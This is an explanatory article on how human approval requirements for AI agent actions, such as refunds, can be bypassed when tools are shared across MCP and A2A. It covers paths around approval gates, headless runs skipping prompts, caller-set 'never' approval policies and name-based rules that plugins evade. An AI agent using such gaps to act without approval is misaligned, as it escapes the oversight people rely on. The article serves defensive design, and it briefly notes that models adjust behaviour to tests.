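# When a human approval requirement survives being shared across agent protocols

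## Approval prompts, tools and the protocols that share them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by looking up an order, deleting a file or paying out money. Some actions are risky enough that the software's owner wants an approval requirement, a rule that the action may happen only after an authorised person has agreed to it. Developers often build this rule into the one program they expect the agent to work through. Since late 2024, open protocols have made it easy to offer one tool to many programs, and since 2025 they have also made it easy for one company's agent to hand work to another's. Composition means connecting separately built systems so that they act as one. An approval requirement that held in one of those systems may not hold in the composed system.

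### One tool call inside a harness

A language model produces output and nothing more. It cannot pay anybody. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a harness, which is the program around the model that passes it tools, runs its tool calls and shows prompts to the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a harness in this sense. A tool is a function with a name, a description and a list of the values it accepts. The harness gives the model these descriptions along with the user's request, and a tool call then goes through up to four steps:

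1. The model proposes. It writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in the values. Nothing has happened in the world yet.
2. The harness checks. Ordinary code compares the proposed call with the harness's rules, which may allow the call, forbid it, or make it depend on the values (a small payment passes, a large one does not).
3. A person may have to answer. If the rules require approval, the harness stops, shows somebody the tool and the values, and waits for a yes or a no.
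4. The tool runs. The harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which goes on from there. After a no, the model gets a refusal instead.

The approval gate is the software that holds an action until the approval arrives. Here it is in the harness, in steps 2 and 3. It guards the effect, meaning the change a tool call makes in the world, such as paying money or deleting records. The gate is ordinary code and does not rely on the model's compliance, so the model cannot make an unapproved payment as long as this harness is its only way to reach the tool.

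That condition is met automatically in the simplest arrangement, where the tool is a function in the harness's own source code. Nobody else can call the tool, and it ships together with the gate, but protocols separate the two.

### MCP: one tool, many programs

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard that lets a client program discover and call tools offered by a server. According to Granados's *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026), it was meant to connect AI applications with external systems, so that a model could do the steps it had previously only listed for the user. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that started with contributions from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, has hosted the protocol since December 2025. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published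 that day, reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits and more than 950 servers in Anthropic's directory for its Claude products. A company that puts a tool on an MCP server can therefore expect many existing programs to be able to call it without new code.

MCP has three roles. The host is the application the user works in; it manages the connection to the model and creates the clients. Each client runs inside the host and connects to exactly one server. A server offers tools and may run on the same machine as the host or on a remote one. The harness is therefore the host, and it contains one client for each server it uses.

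The protocol's designers wanted servers to be easy to write, so they put the complicated duties on the host. According to the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host enforces consent requirements and handles the user's authorisation decisions. A server gets only the information it needs and cannot see the whole conversation or look into other servers. This division is sensible, but it means that the approval gate is normally on the caller's side of the connection, and each caller has its own.

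An exchange begins when the client requests the list of tools, which the server may shorten for callers with fewer permissions. Once the model has picked a tool, the client sends a call. For a refund tool, following the message format in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and leaving out the routine metadata, the call looks like this:

```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: issue_refund

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
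 "params": {"name": "issue_refund",
            "arguments": {"order": "4812", "amount_cents": 90000}}}
```

The server runs the function and replies:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Refund of EUR 900.00 entered for order 4812"}],
            "isError": false}}
```

The missing metadata is the protocol version, the client program's name and a list of what the client supports. Each request must include all three because the July revision of MCP removed sessions, so any copy of the server can now answer any request without knowing what came before. A server can also reply with a question for the user before it finishes the call, which is called elicitation.

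### A2A: one agent, another agent's work

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another whose inner workings it cannot see. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), MCP handles connections between AI applications and tools or data, while A2A handles communication between independent agents. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. The first stable version followed in March 2026, and on 17 August 2026 the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists uses already in production, including Huawei's phone assistant Celia, which passes long-running jobs over A2A to agents inside other companies' apps.

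The client agent is the one that wants something done, on behalf of a user or of another system. The remote agent is the one that does it. It publishes an agent card, a short file at a fixed web address that describes its skills, how to reach it and how to log in. The client agent reads the card and sends a message, usually in ordinary language. The remote agent may answer at once, or it may open a task, a unit of work with its own identifier and a state that the client agent can follow (working, completed, waiting for input and so on). In the format of the A2A specification, again without the routine fields, a client agent might send:

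```
POST /message:send

{"message": {"messageId": "msg-1",
             "parts": [{"text": "Order 4812 arrived broken. Please refund it in full, EUR 900."}]}}
```

and receive:

```
{"task": {"id": "task-77",
          "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
          "artifacts": [{"artifactId": "result-1",
                         "parts": [{"text": "Order 4812 refunded."}]}]}}
```

Between those two messages the remote agent probably called one or more tools, but none of those calls appear in the reply. In the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) stresses that the caller gets a card, a task identifier and a series of states, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Ghumare adds that an agent that takes work over A2A will in practice call MCP servers to do it. A request can therefore cross two protocols before it has any effect in the world, and the party that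 started it sees only the first.

The line between tools and agents is also less firm than the split between the two protocols implies. In *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026) built the same team of agents twice, once on each protocol. The team had to turn a written description into a software model, with some agents checking the work of another. MCP could coordinate the agents with less machinery than A2A, though the developers had to write their own handling of conversation state and of each task's life cycle. The study tested only one fixed workflow, but that is enough to show that something listed as a tool on an MCP server may have a whole agent behind it, with tools of its own.

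### Gateways

Companies that run many tool servers often put a gateway in front of them, which is a program that forwards, checks or refuses calls from clients. Agentgateway, an Agentic AI Foundation project, does this and also tracks the traffic for its operator.

The two header lines at the top of the refund call are largely for gateways. Since the July revision, every MCP request over HTTP has to name its method and tool in headers, so that a gateway can route or authorise the call without opening the body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Those headers identify a call to `issue_refund` but not the €900 amount, which is in the body. To check the amount, the gateway can open the body, or the tool's author can mark the amount so that clients also copy it into a header. Marking works for whole numbers, text and true-or-false values but not for decimal numbers, which is a small practical reason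 to state amounts in cents.

### The refund example

For example, an online retailer's accounts department might work in a harness with a refund tool. The tool writes refund entries in the company's ledger, and each morning the bank pays out whatever refund entries the ledger holds. The company requires a finance officer to approve refunds above €500, and the developers have built this rule into the accounts harness as an approval gate. A refund of €450 goes straight through. When the model proposes €900 for order 4812, the harness shows the finance officer the order and the amount, and sends the call only if the officer approves. The refund tool already sits on an MCP server, but the rule holds at this stage because only the accounts harness connects to that server and only the refund tool writes refunds to the ledger.

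Over the following year the company makes four changes, each reasonable on its own. It opens the refund server to the support team's harness, because support clerks were forwarding every broken parcel to accounts. That harness has its own confirmation prompt, which the clerk on duty answers. Then somebody sets up a nightly job that refunds returned parcels. The job is a headless run, an agent run with no person present to answer a prompt. Next, the company connects with a partner, an online marketplace that resells its goods. The partner's complaints agent can now send requests over A2A to the agent in the support harness, which calls the refund tool on its behalf. Finally, the analysts get a general database tool that runs any statement they or their agent write, and the ledger is one of the databases it can change.

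A path is a way for a caller to cause the effect, which here is a refund entry in the ledger and the payment that follows it. There are now five such paths.

| Path | Route to the ledger | Who is at hand |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Accounts harness, then the refund tool over MCP | Finance officer |
| Support | Support harness, then the refund tool over MCP | Support clerk |
| Nightly | Headless run, then the refund tool over MCP | Nobody |
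| Partner | Partner's agent, then the support harness over A2A, then the refund tool over MCP | Possibly someone at the partner |
| Database | Analysts' harness, then the database tool, without the refund tool | Analyst |

The accounts harness hasn't changed. It still holds every refund above €500 until the finance officer approves it, and it would pass the same test it passed a year ago. But the finance department presumably cared about any money leaving the company, and the rule covered all of that money only while the harness was the only way to send it. Now that there is another way, the rule covers only the refunds that go through the harness.

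The question is more pressing when money is involved than when a tool only drafts emails. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that tasks with irreversible effects, such as a financial trade or a deleted database, call for stricter controls than tasks that can be undone. They also worry about long delegation chains. When agent A delegates to B and B to C, each may do whatever looks permissible without asking whether it fits what the first party wanted, and a mistake travels down the chain. The partner path is a short chain of this kind that does not include the finance officer.

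Whether people review approval prompts well is a separate question from whether the approval requirement survives being shared across protocols, though the two are easy to confuse. A finance officer who gets two hundred prompts a day may approve the €900 refund without reading the prompt, and Tomašev and colleagues think it crucial to find out how many agents an expert can oversee before fatigue sets in. But even a careful officer can't review a refund if the prompt never reaches them.

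The other is whether the model behaves well. Researchers have found that frontier models adjust their behaviour to tests, at least in controlled settings, so a gate that does not rely on the model's honesty is a reasonable precaution. But the nightly job can break the refund rule even when the model behaves well. The model is instructed to refund returned goods. It reads that order 4812 came back broken, finds a refund tool in its list, and enters €900.

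## State the approval requirement so that it can be checked

The rule is that a finance officer must approve refunds above €500. The nightly job entered a €900 refund for order 4812, and no finance officer looked at it. Suppose, though, that a finance officer had approved €900 for the same order that morning, for a refund that the accounts team made a minute later. Whether the job broke the rule is then unclear, because the rule doesn't specify whether one approval can cover two payments, how long an approval lasts or whether it can come after the payment. Before anyone can check a system against the rule, someone has to write out each of these points as a condition on events that the system can record.

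### Six requirements

A run is a sequence of events in the order they happened, such as everything that affected refunds on one Tuesday. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) modelled a program as the set of runs it can produce, and a property as a set of runs. The program has the property if all its runs belong to that set. Their runs consist of program states, but events such as approvals and payments are more convenient here.

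In an approval event, a named person agrees to a refund of a certain amount on a certain order. In a refund event, the ledger gains a refund entry or an existing entry changes. A refund is large if it exceeds €500. For a large refund at position i in the run, m(i) is the position of the approval that covers it. F is the set of people who are finance officers when they give the approval, and S is the set of all runs the system can produce. "A finance officer must approve" then contains six requirements:

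| Name | In words | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | The approval comes before the refund | m(i) < i |
| Matching | It concerns the same order and amount | order(m(i)) = order(i) and amount(m(i)) = amount(i) |
| Authorised | A finance officer gave it | person(m(i)) ∈ F |
| Recent | It is at most one hour old | time(i) − time(m(i)) ≤ 1 hour |
| Single-use | It covers no other refund | if i ≠ i′, then m(i) ≠ m(i′) |
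| Refusable | The approver could have refused | for every run in S with an approval at position j, S has another run that is identical before j and has a refusal at j |

The same approval has to meet all of the first five conditions. Otherwise a run could pass by combining a clerk's approval of the right refund with an officer's approval of a different one. If the log doesn't record which approval each refund relied on, a checker has to look for an assignment m that works, and the run passes if there is one.

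The company chooses both the one-hour limit and how to count amounts. Under the current condition, two refunds of €450 on the same order need no approval because neither is large. If the finance department cares about the total per order, the condition has to add up all refunds on that order so far. This makes the formula longer but no harder to check.

### One day of refunds

The run below has eight events and uses all five paths from the refund example.

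| | Time | Event | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Finance officer approves €900 for order 4812 | Approval for event 2 |
| 2 | 09:01 | Accounts harness enters €900 for order 4812 | Meets the first five |
| 3 | 09:30 | Analyst's agent changes that entry to €9,000 through the database tool | Breaks matching and single-use |
| 4 | 10:15 | Support clerk approves €700 for order 4820 | Approval from outside F |
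| 5 | 10:16 | Support harness enters €700 for order 4820 | Breaks authorised |
| 6 | 15:00 | Partner's request leads to an entry of €800 for order 4826 | Breaks prior |
| 7 | 15:20 | Finance officer notices and approves €800 for order 4826 | Too late for event 6 |
| 8 | 23:00 | Nightly job enters €900 for order 4812 | Breaks recent and single-use |

On Wednesday morning the bank pays out €11,400, of which a finance officer had approved €900 in advance.

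Event 8 is the nightly refund again. A check that required only an earlier approval by a finance officer for the right order and amount would accept event 1 and allow the refund. That approval is invalid here only because it is too old and has already been used.

The officer presumably gave the approval in event 7 to tidy up the record, but that approval is unused and valid until 16:20. A second €800 refund for order 4826, entered through any path before then, would meet the first five requirements. An officer who wants to accept a refund after the fact should therefore record something other than an approval.

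The table has no verdict on whether the approvers could have refused, because nothing in the run bears on it.

### What a single run can show

Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property makes this difference precise. Informally, a safety property rules out some "bad thing". Formally, P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is a position i such that no continuation of the first i events belongs to P:

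σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σ[1..i]β ∉ P

A violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair it. One example is first come, first served, where the violation is serving a request while an earlier one is still waiting.

The first five requirements are safety properties. Each is violated when a large refund enters the ledger without a suitable approval. Event 6 broke the rule at 15:00, and the approval at 15:20 could not change that. An auditor can therefore prove a violation using only the log through that event.

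Safety properties never require anything to happen, though. A gate that turned down every large refund without asking anyone would meet all five requirements. For customers to get their money, the company also needs a requirement such as "every request eventually gets an answer". Alpern and Schneider classify this as a liveness property, which means that any unfinished run can still meet it. They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so in their framework these two kinds are enough to express any requirement.

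Refusable falls outside that framework because it is not a condition on individual runs. Suppose one version of the accounts harness gives the officer working Approve and Refuse buttons, while in another version a bug makes both buttons record an approval. On a day when the officer wants to approve every refund, both versions produce exactly the same run, but the officer could have refused only in the first. A requirement that some outcome remains possible is called a possibility property, and no single run can confirm or refute it.

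Refusable requires only that the officer be able to refuse. If the officer refuses and the money goes out anyway, that refund has no approval and breaks the prior requirement, which is a safety property. Refusable also covers only what the software makes possible. An officer who expects trouble for every refusal may not feel free to press the refuse button, even if it works.

### What a gate can enforce

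An approval gate should prevent violations rather than leave them for an auditor to find afterwards. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies software can enforce by monitoring a run and stopping it just before a violation. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems are monitors of this kind, and so is an approval gate. A gate usually refuses one call and lets the agent continue instead of ending the run, but Schneider found that allowing this milder response does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

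The result is that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor has information about one run, so the policy must judge each run by itself.
2. The monitor has no information about the future. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must stop it, even if a later event might have put things right, because the run could end before that event. A rule that let an officer approve a refund at any later time would fail here.
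3. The monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many events, since otherwise it never acts.

Together these conditions describe safety properties, and Refusable fails the first one. Schneider also infers that if a monitor can enforce a policy, removing some of a system's possible runs never breaks that policy. But removing all the runs in which the officer refuses makes the remaining approvals no longer refusable, so a monitor can't enforce Refusable.

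When a monitor can't enforce a policy, it can sometimes enforce a stricter one instead. Monitors meant to stop information leaks do this, but they also forbid some harmless runs. This approach doesn't help with refusable. If the stricter policy permits even one run that contains an approval, it also permits a system that can produce only that run, and nobody can refuse in such a system. The only stricter policy that works is therefore one that forbids all approvals. To establish that an officer can refuse, somebody has to examine the software or try refusing in a test.

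Some later monitors can insert or suppress actions as well as stop the run, which lets them enforce certain policies that are not safety properties. But they still work from a single run, so they are no better able to establish refusability.

Nor is every safety property enforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. The violation is easy to recognise, but it consists of time passing, which no monitor can stop. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this into a general distinction between events that a monitor can prevent and events that it can only observe. They compared two policies:

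- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. A monitor can enforce this by counting clock ticks and blocking logins.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. A monitor can't enforce this, because when the time runs out there is nothing left to block.

The requirement that an approval be recent resembles the first policy. The gate cannot stop an approval from ageing, but it can block the refund once the approval is more than an hour old. The requirement that the finance officer answer within an hour resembles the second. The company can ask for a prompt answer, measure how long it takes and complain if it is late, but a gate cannot guarantee it.

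Basin and colleagues also class role changes as events that most systems can only observe. If a finance officer leaves on Friday and the gate still has last week's list, it will accept approvals from someone who is no longer in F. The authorised requirement is therefore enforceable only if role changes reach the gate in time, because a monitor enforces a policy only over the events that reach it.

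### Which refunds the rule covers

All the formulas so far begin with "a large refund at position i". The scope of the rule is the set of events that this phrase picks out, and at least three wordings would have seemed natural to the people who built the accounts harness:

- Every refund made through this harness. In the run above, this covers event 2 only. Event 2 meets the first five requirements, so the run passes.
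- Every refund made with the refund tool. This covers events 2, 5, 6 and 8, and the run first fails at event 5.
- Every refund. This covers event 3 as well, and the run fails already at 09:30.

The requirements are identical in all three cases, so a developer who tests the accounts harness and an auditor who reads the ledger can reach opposite conclusions on the same day without either making a mistake.

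A year earlier they would have agreed, because the three wordings covered the same events in every possible run. Since the company's four changes, the rule still holds for "every refund made through this harness" but no longer for "every refund".

Schneider described this problem using a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The formal rule matches the informal one only if every way of sending a message counts as a "send" event, so whoever writes the rule has to find them all, including any that may be buried deep in the system. In the refund example, defining the event by its effect makes this easier. "The ledger gains or changes a refund entry" covers the analyst's edit even if whoever wrote the rule never thought of the database tool, while "somebody calls `issue_refund`" misses that edit.

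### How the source of a rule fixes its scope

The person who states the requirement can't always choose its scope, because the scope depends on where the rule comes from. A rule that exists only as a setting in a harness covers what the harness does. A law or company policy usually has a different scope, and a developer who turns it into a setting may narrow it without noticing.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Most of these oversight duties are possibility requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it. The article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action beforehand. A log of approvals therefore can't show that an overseer was able to override the system, just as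 it can't show that the finance officer was able to refuse.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is a safety property that combines the prior, matching and authorised requirements, with two approvers instead of one. The rule sets no time limit, and one confirmed identification may support several actions. It does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

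The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In the terms used above, the deployer has to choose F with care. The article also allows some approvals to come after the action. Police who use AI to search recorded material for a suspect must generally request authorisation beforehand or, at the latest, within 48 hours. No gate can enforce the later deadline. A gate could require authorisation beforehand, but that stricter rule would block some lawful searches.

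Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

The scope of these duties depends largely on what a system is for. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) base the intended purpose on the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the draft, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. A company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties. Adding an approval step doesn't change the classification,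 as the law firm Arthur Cox points out in its summary of the draft.

This scope is wider than one harness in some respects. The Act requires oversight to address foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* includes misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. A provider who can expect other agents to call the system therefore can't design its oversight for a single user. But the scope is also narrower than "every refund", because refunding parcels is not among the uses in Annex III. The retailer's agents are therefore probably not high-risk, and the oversight duties would not apply to any of the five paths. If the retailer used one of those agents to screen job applicants, the duties would apply to that use.

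The finance department wrote the retailer's own policy to control money leaving the company, so it applies to every refund, no matter which program makes it or whether an employee types it into the ledger by hand. In checkable form, the policy is that no refund above €500 may enter the ledger, by any route, unless a finance officer who was able to refuse has approved that order and amount, for that refund alone, within the previous hour.

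## Trace every path to the tool and find where approval is enforced

To find out whether the combined system obeys the retailer's policy, somebody has to list every route into the ledger and check where, if anywhere, each one requires a finance officer's approval.

### Complete mediation

Security engineers faced this problem on early shared computers. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report to the US Air Force, describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. Anderson required that the software doing this be protected from tampering by programs, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

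In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made it a general design principle that the check must run on every attempt, and named this principle complete mediation. They included attempts made during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal use. They were also suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check.

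An approval gate waits for a person, which their mechanisms did not, but the principle carries over and has a simple form as a condition on a graph. Draw a node for each program, and an arrow from one program to another if the first can make the second act. Let C be the set of callers, e the effect and g the gate. Complete mediation then requires that:

every path from a caller in C to e passes through g

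Equivalently, no caller in C can reach e after the tester deletes g from the drawing. This condition is easier to check because a search from the callers needs to visit each program and each arrow only once, while a large system can have far more paths than programs. If there are several gates, the tester deletes them all before searching.

### The path test

The test has four steps:

1. List the callers. It is safer to start at the effect and work backwards, because a team can usually name the programs it connected itself but not those that other teams connected. For the ledger, this means finding every login that can write to it, then every program that holds such a login, then everyone who can call those programs. Scheduled jobs, scripts that restore backups and people with direct database access all count. MCP requests do include the calling program's name, but the program fills that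 in itself, so the login is better evidence.
2. Draw the routes. A harness that runs in several modes needs one node per mode, since a prompt that appears in one mode may not appear in another. If a tool has a whole agent behind it, the drawing also needs arrows to everything that agent can call.
3. Mark the gates. A program counts as a gate only if it enforces the written requirement. The support harness has a confirmation prompt, but a clerk answers it, so for the finance department's rule it stays unmarked.
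4. Delete the marked nodes and search. If a caller can still reach the effect, the route it takes is a path on which nobody has to approve.

For the refund example, the drawing looks like this:

```
accounts staff ----> accounts harness ---+
support clerk ---+                       |
                 +-> support harness ----+--> refund server ---+
partner's agent -+                       |                     |
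scheduler ---------> nightly run --------+                     +--> ledger --> refund entry
analyst -----------> analysts' harness -----> database tool ---+
```

The company could put a gate that enforces the whole policy in any of these programs. The result of the test depends on which one it chooses:

| Gate in | Paths covered | Callers who can still avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts harness (as now) | 1 | Support clerk, partner's agent, scheduler, analyst |
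| Support harness | 2 | Accounts staff, scheduler, analyst |
| Refund server | 4 | Analyst |
| Ledger | 5 | Nobody |

The number of paths covered, even four out of five, is a poor guide to the amount of money at risk. On the Tuesday in the earlier example, the bank was due to pay out €10,500 that no finance officer had approved in advance. A gate in the refund server would have held the refunds of €700, €800 and €900 from the support harness, the partner and the nightly job, €2,400 in all. The other €8,100 came from the analyst's edit through the database tool. A gate in the ledger would have held that edit as well as the refunds.

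If the company can't change the ledger software, it needs more than one gate. By Menger's theorem in graph theory, the smallest number of gates that covers every path equals the largest number of paths that share no program before the ledger. Here that number is two, because one path can go through the refund server and another through the database tool, but any third path would share one of those programs. Gates in those two programs would cover all five paths. Gates in the four harnesses would too, but they would miss a fifth harness connected to the refund server later, which a gate in the server would cover.

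These counts show only where a gate could stop a refund. A gate in the refund server would still need a way to get an answer from a finance officer at 23:00, when the nightly job runs.

### Paths around the prompts in Claude Code

Real products also have paths like these. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* documents three cases where a prompt that users may rely on does not appear.

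Claude Code is usually a client of MCP servers, but the command `claude mcp serve` turns it into a server, so that another program can use its tools to read and edit files. Those calls reach the tools without the confirmation prompts of an ordinary Claude Code session. Anthropic warns that the connecting client is responsible for asking the user to confirm individual calls, so approval depends on what the client's developers built. A desktop application may well have a good prompt, but a quickly written script probably has none, and a developer who has only used Claude Code directly may not realise that its prompts no longer apply.

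In headless runs, Claude Code loads a project's MCP servers without asking for approval. The project lists these servers in a file called `.mcp.json`, which is shared with everyone who works on it. An entry can be a command that starts a program on the user's own machine, so there is good reason to ask first. Claude Code does ask in interactive sessions, but it can't show the question in a `claude -p` run (which runs a prompt without an interactive session), in a program built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, or in a cloud session. If the retailer's nightly job were a `claude -p` run, a colleague could add a server to the project file in the afternoon and the job would load it that night.

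The missing approval step here is the question about the server. Claude Code still applies its permission rules to individual tool calls, so loading the refund server would not by itself authorise a refund. To keep a server out of headless runs, a company can name it in `disabledMcpjsonServers`, which blocks it in every permission mode. It can also exclude the project's settings or start the run with a flag that admits only the servers listed on the command line.

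Claude Code closed a related gap in version 2.1.238. A server's configuration can name a shell command, the `headersHelper`, that produces the login details for the connection. In earlier versions, headless runs executed the helpers in a project's file without checking whether the user trusted the project's folder. Claude Code now skips these helpers until someone accepts the trust dialog for that exact folder, and until then it connects with only the fixed headers in the configuration. A record of the path test should therefore include version numbers, because an update can add or remove a gate without anyone at the company changing the drawing.

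The last case is closest to the retailer's problem. Organisations can add MCP servers to their Claude accounts as connectors and set a rule for each tool. If an administrator sets a tool to `ask`, Claude Code prompts on every call, even in modes that normally skip prompts and even if a user's own rule allows the tool. In a mode that never prompts, Claude Code refuses the call. But the `ask` setting never reaches Claude Code in the desktop app's local and SSH sessions, where the app delivers the connectors itself.

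Suppose the retailer offers its refund server as a connector and sets `issue_refund` to `ask`. An accountant working in the terminal gets a prompt for every refund. If the same accountant opens a local session in the desktop app, ordinary permission rules apply instead. If the accountant once made a rule allowing the tool, a €900 refund could go through without a prompt.

The stricter setting, `blocked`, does carry over, because the desktop app removes blocked tools before it delivers the connector. But blocking a tool also removes it from ordinary Claude chat, and an administrator can't block it in one place and keep it in the other. The remaining option is to turn off Claude Code in the desktop app altogether. Even where the `ask` prompt appears, the person using the session answers it, so it would satisfy the retailer's policy only if that person were a finance officer.

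### Codex as a server: the caller controls the gate

OpenAI connected its coding agent, Codex, to MCP differently. The command `codex mcp-server` offers two main tools: `codex` starts a session with a prompt, and `codex-reply` continues it. The client hands over a whole task, and Codex's own harness runs the commands and edits the files. Codex's approval gate therefore stays on the path, whereas `claude mcp serve` gives the client the tools behind the gate.

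According to OpenAI's *Codex MCP Server Interface [experimental]* (version 0.152.0), the server sends the client a request when it needs approval to run a command or change files, and the client must answer "allow" or "deny". In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's *Codex MCP Server Interface [experimental]* (2025), these requests arrived as MCP elicitations and the client had four possible answers. One of them, `approved_for_session`, also approved similar actions for the rest of the session. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of remembered answer, and it would break the single-use requirement.

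This arrangement meets the path condition but not Anderson's requirement that programs be unable to tamper with the check. The client answers the approval questions, and an answer of "allow" contains nothing to show that a person gave it. The client can also prevent the questions from being asked, because it may set the approval policy when it starts a session. OpenAI's *将 Codex 与 Agents SDK 搭配使用*, the Chinese edition of its guide to using Codex with other agents, lists the policy values `untrusted`, `on-request` and `never`.

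The caller making this choice is often a model. The English edition of OpenAI's *Use Codex with the Agents SDK* shows developers how to build a small browser game with a team of agents. Six of the sample agents can call Codex, and all six have instructions to call it with the approval policy `never`. This is reasonable for a throwaway game, but a developer who copies the example into a more serious project also copies the instruction to waive approval.

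The same instructions set Codex's sandbox, a restriction enforced by the operating system, to `workspace-write`. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, the sandbox limits what Codex can touch, typically to the current workspace, while a separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. With approvals off, the sandbox still limits the damage, but it can't replace the missing approval because it doesn't prompt anyone for a decision.

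OpenAI deprecated `codex mcp-server` on 24 August 2026. Vaughan reported in *codex mcp-server Is Deprecated* (2026) that the command still started six days later, with a warning. Its replacement, the Codex App Server, uses OpenAI's own protocol. OpenAI first tried to run its extension for the VS Code editor over MCP, but found it hard to make MCP's rules fit an editor.

The new interface divides control in much the same way. In OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, as of April 2026, the server asks the client to approve commands and file changes, but the client can set the approval policy to `never` when it starts a conversation. Administrators can impose requirements on a machine, including allow-lists, so a tester should check whether these rule out `never`.

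The same documentation describes a separate App Server method, `thread/shellCommand`, for shell commands that the user starts. It runs them with full access, outside the sandbox, so a tester tracing paths to that machine's files has to include it as a separate path. The server could also accept connections over a network, a feature that OpenAI labelled experimental and unsupported. Connections from other machines needed no login by default at the time. With that default, anyone who could reach the port could call the server and choose the approval policy.

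### Why a gate on a tool's name misses refunds

Many harnesses let their users attach an approval rule to the name of a tool. OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, the manual page on Codex as an MCP client, describes settings for a whole server and for single tools. If the accounts team used Codex and had given the refund server the name `refunds`, its rule could look like this:

```
[mcp_servers.refunds.tools.issue_refund]
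approval_mode = "prompt"
```

The rule makes Codex ask before it calls `issue_refund` on that server, but either of these two calls can change the ledger:

```
issue_refund(order="4812", amount_cents=90000)

run_sql("UPDATE refunds SET amount_cents = 900000 WHERE order_id = '4812'")
```

The second is the analyst's edit, and the rule doesn't mention `run_sql`. The team could add a rule for `run_sql`, but then the analysts would have to approve every harmless query, and they would soon stop reading the prompts. The team could also try to stop only the statements that change refunds, but that requires working out what a statement will do before it runs, which is harder than looking for the word "refunds". For example, a statement can call a stored procedure that changes the table, and the table's name doesn't have to appear in the call. Tools that run shell commands or operate a browser have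 the same problem, since each can do many different things under one name.

Even a rule for the right tool can fail if the tool goes by another name. In Claude Code, users can install a plugin that contains an MCP server, and they can write hooks, which are scripts that run at set points such as just before a tool call. A hook can act as a gate by refusing the call. But Claude Code puts the plugin's name into the names of the plugin's tools. If a plugin called `my-plugin` contains a server called `database-tools`, the full name of its query tool is:

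```
mcp__plugin_my-plugin_database-tools__query
```

According to Anthropic, a hook for `mcp__database-tools__.*` never runs for the plugin's version of the server, even though it appears to cover the tool. Codex also keeps plugin server settings under a separate heading, so a tester who finds a rule for `mcp_servers.refunds` should check whether the same server is also installed through a plugin.

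Web addresses are no more reliable than names. Claude Code lets administrators allow or deny servers by address, but in cloud sessions a proxy rewrites each connector's address, so a pattern written for the original address no longer matches. Somebody will probably notice if an allow list blocks a connector for this reason, but there may be no sign that a deny list has let one through.

One name can also refer to two servers. If a user's personal settings and the project file both define a local server called `refunds`, a terminal session uses the project's definition and a local session in the desktop app uses the personal one. Someone who tests the rule in the terminal may be testing a different program from the one a colleague uses in the app.

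The list of names can also grow during a session. An MCP server can announce that its tools have changed, and Claude Code then fetches the new list without reconnecting. If the refund server gained a tool called `issue_store_credit` that also wrote to the ledger, a rule that named only `issue_refund` would not cover it.

The analysts presumably need to read the ledger but not change it, so a read-only login would be a simpler remedy than a longer list of names. Anthropic recommends this kind of login in its example of connecting a database to Claude Code, so that queries can't modify data. If the retailer gave the database tool a read-only login, the arrow from that tool to the ledger would disappear from the drawing. Four paths would remain, and a gate in the refund server would cover all of them until somebody created another login that can write to the ledger.

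## Check what MCP and A2A carry across a connection

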